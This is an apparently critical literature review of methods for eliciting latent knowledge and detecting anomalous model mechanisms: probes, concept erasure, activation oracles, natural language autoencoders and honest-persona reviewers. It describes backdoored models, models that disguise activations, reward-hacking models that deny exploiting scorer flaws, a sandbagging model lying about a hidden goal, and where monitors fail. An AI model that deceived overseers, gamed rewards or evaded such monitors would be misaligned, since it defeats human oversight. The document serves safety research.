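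The test set also makes the task easier. Suppose the protector rigs the shine measurement but the diamond stays in the vault. A detector of tampering should raise an alarm, but a detector of missing diamonds should not. Roger and colleagues left such cases out of the test set because either kind of detector would remove the incentive to tamper. This makes sense for training an AI, but a detector can then score well without translating "the diamond is in the vault", since it might report only that something has interfered with the sensors.

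### When the detector learns what an auditor would notice

The evidence probe's most informative failure came when Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. This should make the probe's training task very easy, but the probe no longer worked on fake positives. They suggest that it learned to answer "would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "is there any tampering?". The answers differ when tampering succeeds completely.

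I think this is the closest these experiments come to a human simulator. The answers about the overseer and about the tampering match throughout the probe's training data, and the probe learns the one about the overseer because it is easier to read from the activations. When Roger and colleagues trained a whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering, without first training it to predict measurements, some versions reached 0.90 to 0.95. They suspect that learning to predict measurements makes a model track whether evidence will turn up. If so, a detector built on a good predictor of observations starts at a disadvantage.

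### Hiding the predicted measurements

None of these methods penalises late reads. All the probes read the last layer at the position where the model predicts whether all measurements will be positive. Roger and colleagues chose this position because they thought it the most likely to contain information about the true outcome. The dirtiness probe may depend on this position, because it is meant to detect strangeness that affects the measurements and not just any unusual feature of the text.

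Concept erasure comes closest to preventing a detector from relying on the predicted measurements. It removes the direction between the average activations of untrusted positives and those of untrusted negatives. To see why this can help, suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 if the model predicts that all measurements will be positive, the second is 1 if the diamond is there, and both are otherwise 0. A real positive is then at (1, 1), a fake positive at (1, 0) and a negative at (0, 0).

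If one in five untrusted positives is fake, as in the diamond training data, the average positive is at (1, 0.8) and the average negative at (0, 0). Removing the direction (1, 0.8) leaves only each point's position along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 1). Up to a constant factor, these positions are:

- real positive: −0.8 + 1 = 0.2
- negative: 0
- fake positive: −0.8

Trusted positives are also at 0.2 and trusted negatives at 0. A probe that learns to score trusted positives above trusted negatives will therefore score fake positives lowest.

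If f is the share of fakes among the untrusted positives, the trusted positives and negatives are only f apart after erasure. When fakes are rare, the probe has little to learn from, and noise in the activations can easily hide the difference. This fits the finding that concept erasure overtook the other probes on the diamond dataset when fakes were common relative to real positives.

The paper claims that the erasure leaves no linear information in either the trusted or the untrusted set about whether the measurements are positive. That can't be right for the trusted set, because a linear probe could then learn nothing from it. The formula uses only the untrusted set to find the direction to erase, which leaves some information in the trusted activations.

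The stories isolate the effect of erasure fairly well. The trusted probe and the concept-erasure probe have the same training examples and labels, and the only difference is that the latter has a direction removed that summarizes the predicted measurements. The trusted probe scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives above real ones, while the concept-erasure probe did better than the simple baselines. Removing the direction therefore made a substantial difference. But the evidence probe did better still with nothing removed, and on function correctness concept erasure did worse than the baselines.

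This is only indirect support for a penalty on late reads. Erasure removes one direction from the last layer but leaves anything the activations encode about the measurements in a more complicated way. Roger and colleagues did not penalize a detector for the computation behind what it reads or compare detectors at different depths, so the late-read penalty is untested on this benchmark. They also did not train an AI to evade the detectors, which the search for good plans in the vault would in effect do.

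Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried a different approach on the benchmark. They propose learning a set of concepts instead of just one when a shortcut and the truth agree on all the labelled data. In the vault, one concept might track the diamond and another the sensors, but developers would still have to decide which was which.

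### Looking for unusual reasons

Most later work on this problem addresses the more general question of whether the model produced its output for the usual reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced this approach, again using the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. On trusted data, the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond stays in the vault. When someone rigs the cameras, it forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A detector that detected this difference could raise an alarm without translating any of the predictor's concepts.

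A "reason" is hard to define precisely, and ARC has looked for a formal account of explanations. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* instead recommends building increasingly hard benchmarks and better detectors for them. In these benchmarks, the detector gets a reference set of normal inputs and has to flag outputs that the model produces by a different mechanism than the one it uses on those inputs.

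The diamond can be safe for a reason that doesn't appear in the trusted data, such as when the vault stops a robber with a defence nobody has seen before. Roger and colleagues similarly argue that a detector for their task should not flag real positives just because they differ from the trusted examples. Developers who reject every anomaly would lose many of the plans that make a powerful AI worth using.

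### Anomalies in quirky models

EleutherAI, a research group, tested the approach on "quirky" models, which follow a faulty rule when the prompt names Bob but not when it names Alice. A simple detector trained only on Alice's prompts distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, but it might only have been reacting to an unfamiliar name.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this much harder. It used 16 names for each kind of behaviour. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. With one standard detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and in many cases they made it much worse. This suggests that the names contributed a good deal to the earlier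 results.

The standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the average for trusted data, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Johnston and colleagues also tried many other features, including the estimated effect of disabling individual attention heads. They distinguished an *online* setting, where the detector has only trusted data before it must catch an anomaly, from an *offline* one, where it can also use unlabelled test data. For example, a vault owner who must prevent every theft needs a detector that works in the online setting.

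The best offline detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. These averages exclude tasks where a model never learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. Online detectors did modestly worse. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, the average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

The best detector worked almost as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. On Mistral, its AUROC was 0.926 for questions where the two kinds of character agreed and 0.964 where they disagreed. On Llama, it was higher where they agreed, at 0.806 against 0.766. So the detectors respond to something other than mistakes in the output, as the approach requires, though the names could explain part of this.

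EleutherAI found that the weaker results on Llama coincided with a smaller distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob. Llama was also somewhat less quirky, but it had still learned the behaviour and had a lower average loss across the tasks. A model can therefore follow a different rule while its activations stay close to their usual range, and a detector based on distance will then miss it.

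Combining these detectors would not help much either, because the datasets that were hard for one were usually hard for the others. Across datasets, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all the models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

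### Testing the weights instead of the activations

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a reason why activations may not be enough. Current tools for breaking activations into parts show which features are active, but the mechanisms are in the network's parameters. A detector that could identify mechanisms would need to tell when an unusual one was in use, but would not need to describe what each one does.

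Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test the parameters by changing them slightly. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a small trusted set on which the model is known to behave normally.
2. Draw many slightly different versions of the model's parameters, all close to the trained ones.
3. For each version, calculate the loss on every trusted example.
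4. Calculate the loss on the new input as well, using the trained model's own output as the label.
5. Measure how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted examples, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The test uses the model's own output as the label, so it measures what the model did, and developers don't need to know the right answer. They don't need the original training data either.

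Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A small checkerboard in the corner of a picture, for example, might make an image classifier answer "airplane" whatever the picture shows. Across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, their method had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean inputs. On language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their activations. The result on disguised activations matters for ELK because ARC's counterexample to many detectors is a reporter that scrambles its computation.

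Keenan and colleagues' explanation for why this works also suggests where it might fail. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it. They argue that it must therefore depend mostly on combinations of parameters that can change without affecting normal predictions. Changing these combinations affects the loss on the backdoored input but not on the trusted ones.

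A predictor's knowledge of camera tampering need not be separate in this way. To predict the picture from a rigged camera, it may use the same parameters for light, lenses and diamonds as it uses for an untampered one. The losses could then move together even though the diamond is gone. Someone also has to add a backdoor to a model, whereas a predictor would learn about tampering from the same data as everything else it knows. Keenan and colleagues report early evidence that their method can also detect adversarial images and images unlike the training data. Detecting unfamiliar images could help catch tampering in the vault, but it could also flag a new defence that involves no tampering, since that is unlike the training data too.

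## Reporters trained to read language-model activations

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to take in another model's activations and a question in plain English, and write an answer. This is closer to a reporter's job than what detectors and probes do. A detector of unusual mechanisms can warn the vault's owner but can't locate the diamond, and a probe can answer only the question its labels were about.

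These reporters can also succeed in two ways. They can read what the target model has worked out, or they can recover the text it was processing and answer from that text using their own knowledge of the world.

### Asking questions about activations

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the approach in *LatentQA* (2024). Their data are invented conversations in which an instruction gives an AI assistant a personality or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. A decoder receives activations from part of the conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

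Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied data so that the decoder could handle questions unlike those in its training. Their oracle is a copy of the target with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. It works as follows:

1. Run the target on a text and record its activations at some of the tokens after one layer.
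2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer's number, one placeholder for each recorded activation, and the question.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If h is the oracle's own activation and v the recorded one, the sum in step 3 is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added part as long as h, so activations from different layers arrive at comparable strength.

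The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind comes from LatentQA. The second consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true, made from seven existing datasets. In the third and largest kind, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. These examples need no labels, so they can come from any text. The activations come from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target's depth in training, and from the middle layer in tests. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters takes about ten hours on one high-end GPU.

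Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on facts that the text doesn't contain. Some targets had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. Other targets had learned six attributes, such as a favourite food, for each of 100 invented people. The target then read only "My name is" and a name. The oracles for three open models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without any training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

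The open targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the targets could state. But the targets' knowledge was brittle, since they did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. A name alone may not bring all six attributes into the activations. The oracles also answer even when they find nothing, because their training does not teach them to express doubt.

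### The input-only control

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this success depends on the activations. As a control, they gave a language model the original text and the question, but no activations. They used questions from earlier studies covering six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country named in the text. The table gives the share of correct answers.

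| Method | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | Activations at every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, an untrained copy of the target | Activation at one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Control | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

This control corresponds to checking for a human simulator. If a model given only the observations matches the reporter on a test, a human simulator could have passed the test too. Here the text corresponds to the video, and the decoder's general knowledge to the human model. A tie leaves open whether the decoder uses what the target computed, just as questions about thefts in full view can't distinguish the vault's two reporters.

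A language model's text comes at the start of its computation, whereas the predicted video comes at the end of the predictor's. A penalty on reading from late in the computation would therefore not discourage a decoder from recovering the text, and might encourage it.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, this method was right 64% of the time, against 61% for the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. Li and colleagues write that reconstruction is always more accurate, but in their results the decoder does better on athletes' sports and positions.

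Separating the two explanations requires a target that has information the decoder lacks. For this purpose, Li and colleagues created the first test with invented people, in three versions. In one, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name, and the decoder for Llama named the right country 72% of the time. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. In the third, the attributes were invented words, and the decoder got none right.

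When the decoder read activations from a target that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. It gave the answers that someone who saw only the name would guess, which is how a human simulator fails.

The decoder could also report knowledge that the target didn't have. Li and colleagues taught a decoder the invented attributes and attached it to a target that had never seen them. The decoder gave "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been guesses, but even the guesses used words that only the decoder had learned.

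### The same text with different activations

Another way to test a reporter is to keep the text the same and change what the target knows, much as tampering changes the vault but not the video. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) describes such a test, in which the target worked on 25 mathematical problems, each in a complete version and one with a necessary figure missing. The researchers chose 54 fragments that occurred in the target's reasoning on both versions, such as "No, because it's a", and gave the oracle the activations at those words. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing figure.

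The oracle did better when the researchers added a "pirate" direction to the target's activations. At a low strength, the target's text hardly changed and a model reading it detected no difference, but the oracle did. So the oracle can use information in the activations beyond what the text shows, though this may be an easy case because LatentQA's training examples include assistants that talk like pirates.

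The results are also hard to interpret because the oracle shares knowledge with the model whose activations it receives. Qwen3, a Chinese model, avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings although it has information about them. Its oracle's answers often included the missing information. But an ordinary copy of Qwen given the conversation did about as well, and on some subjects the oracle revealed more when it received no activations. The oracle is itself a copy of Qwen, and its training seems to have loosened the restrictions on its answers.

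In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the oracle's incentive to recover text. They had another model split a record of the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions instead of the LatentQA examples raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a benchmark where chance is zero. Further changes, including reading five neighbouring layers starting a little before 60% of the way through the model, raised it to 0.435.

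Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle trained for a narrow task could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. They also trained a version of the oracle that received the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held on all tasks, the oracles would be no more useful for monitoring a model than models that read the text.

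The twin could do well because it is a copy of the target and can recompute much of what the target computed by reading the same text. The control in Li and colleagues' first experiment had the same advantage, since the text reader and the target were the same model. A person watching the vault's video lacks it, because he can't rerun the predictor in his head. A tie with a text-reading copy is therefore weaker evidence of human simulation than a tie with an independent reader would be.

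An oracle can also score well on average but miss nearly all of one model's lies. In an experiment in *Telling FIBS*, an oracle given only activations separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, depending on the model. But at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, it detected only 6% of the lies told by a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics.

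### Descriptions that let a model rebuild the activations

A more recent approach uses no questions or labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. ARC's contestants wanted to penalise a reporter when a reconstructor succeeded, but here success earns a reward. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the objective, training maximises

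cos(R(V(h)), h)

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description and R rebuilds an activation from it. The cosine is 1 when the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the original.

Since no person writes the labels, the verbalizer has no human mistakes to copy. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective does not require the descriptions to be faithful. It rewards descriptions for distinguishing one activation from others, which they can do while containing false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an example in which a model used the descriptions to pick the true account of an activation from a set of alternatives. The model picked correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations, but in only 56% to 64% when they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one to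 four claims falsified.

More training doesn't necessarily help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) finds that as training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the target will do but also contain more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that results on some auditing tasks can improve early in training and then worsen if training runs long.

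Text recovery can't explain these verbalizers' success on one test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes fine-tuned copies of a model that each hint at a different secret word. When three copies read the same text, a verbalizer trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each.

### Reviews based on information that outsiders lack

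Developers can also change what a reporter has to imitate. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) starts from ARC's worry that if someone who saw only a model's output could have written the training reviews, the reporter's easiest strategy is to simulate that reviewer.

Their training data therefore come from pairs of prompts. For instance, both prompts might ask the model to comment on a user's essay, but only one tells it to avoid upsetting the user. Dietz and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answers and tell it which prompt produced each, so that it can judge whether the instruction changed the answer, which isn't possible from one answer alone. Claude then writes a review as though it were the model describing its own motives, ending in "pass" or "fail". They train an adapter, the "honest persona", on these reviews and switch it on after the model has answered.

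They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented flaws in how a scoring system rates answers, and to deny doing so. One such flaw is a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in brackets. The training reviews didn't contain any of these flaws. The results, in per cent, were:

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
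|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, no adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Honest persona, adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Honest persona, adapter on only for the review | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

The 24-point gap between the best persona and ordinary Llama overstates the value of inside knowledge, because ordinary Llama was not trained to write reviews. An ordinary Llama with the same training would have been a fairer comparison. The paper also describes the exploits as invisible to outsiders, but ordinary Llama caught nearly half of them.

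The written reviews are better evidence because they often named the invented flaw that the model had exploited. The persona could often list several such flaws when asked about itself, even in an empty conversation. A reviewer who knew only the answers could not have learned that a scoring system favored bracketed populations.

However, the best persona doesn't read the activations that produced the answer. Because its adapter stays on throughout, the model processes the whole conversation again with changed weights. The version that leaves the original activations intact scored lower, at 84.8% or 87.3% depending on the training data. Much of the persona's success may come from knowledge stored in the weights rather than from any trace of how the model reached its answer.

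Dietz and colleagues estimated how much the persona relies on shortcuts by swapping the system prompts between answers. The swap reduced accuracy by 9.2 points when a Gemma model had trained on its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on Qwen's. Since Gemma has no access to Qwen's reasoning, they attribute 4.5 of the 9.2 points to shortcuts and the other 4.7 to Gemma's access to its own reasoning. The estimate is crude because it assumes shortcuts matter equally for both sets of answers.

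There are other reasons for caution. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the request for a review. The persona was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it had trained on them, perhaps because the model doesn't represent them as false. An automated attacker that targeted the persona directly needed about four attempts to get it to approve a harmful answer.

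The paired prompts also don't rule out every kind of simulation. The persona sees only one answer and the prompt that produced it, but it could learn to predict what a reviewer who had seen both answers would write. Similarly, ARC pointed out that when an operator stages tampering in the vault and labels the result, a reporter can still simulate a better-informed observer.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes the comparison that Split Personality Training lacks. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" role that answers questions about what the model's assistant role did or would do. They obtained the correct answers to many of these questions by running the assistant several times and seeing what it did. On held-out tests, including tests for flattery and lying under pressure, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside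 model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But these models did worse than an outside monitor without that training, so the observer's lead over them probably exaggerates the benefit. The observer's lead over that monitor also fell to roughly zero when both reasoned before answering.

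Developers can check these labels by running the assistant again. In the vault example, running the predictor again only produces another predicted video, which doesn't reveal whether the diamond is there.

### Asking for the answer that a better evaluator would want

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the feedback is flawed and describe the evaluator, including its flaws, in every training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope that the model already has an idea of what an ideal evaluator would want, and that the new description will lead the model to use it. The method doesn't control what the model reads or how it computes an answer.

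In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, each labelled with one of four political positions. They then asked the model for answers that an unbiased evaluator would approve. An AI judge rated 64.8% of pairs of answers on opposing positions as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels reduced the loss of even-handedness but did not prevent it.

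In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's one-digit sum was correct. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, and approving it earned s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% in the final test. Average accuracy was 73.8% with labels and 51.5% without, although the model's tendency to agree with the user persisted in three of the nine training runs.

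The reward makes this easier than it sounds, because rejecting a wrong sum earns more than approving it whenever s is below 1, as it was in half of the training examples. The model could therefore learn to be honest at labels up to 67% and do the same at 0%. Without a label, approving a wrong sum earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so the comparison model had no incentive to stop agreeing.

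ARC's argument about better-informed observers is a more serious objection. Suppose the vault's training labels describe evaluators who check 10, 40 or 90 of the camera software's hundred weaknesses, and the developers then ask for the answer that an evaluator who misses nothing would want. A reporter might translate the predictor's latent knowledge, but simulating a person who checks all hundred weaknesses would fit the training data equally well. That person would still miss tampering that no human understands. One-digit sums can't reveal this problem, because a careful human evaluator knows the right answer to all of them.

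Harris and colleagues consider the similar possibility that a model will discount an implausible description and think instead of the evaluators it is likely to face. They expect, though they are uncertain, that the model will take the description at least partly at face value, because it contains information about an evaluator the model would otherwise be unsure of. They also argue that describing how feedback falls short is easier than giving perfect feedback, and that the method could be useful without solving the whole problem, for example by making early AI safety researchers more trustworthy. This is a reasonable case for using the method on flaws that developers can describe, such as a tendency to reward flattery. The case is weaker for the vault, where nobody may know which kind of tampering the evaluators miss.
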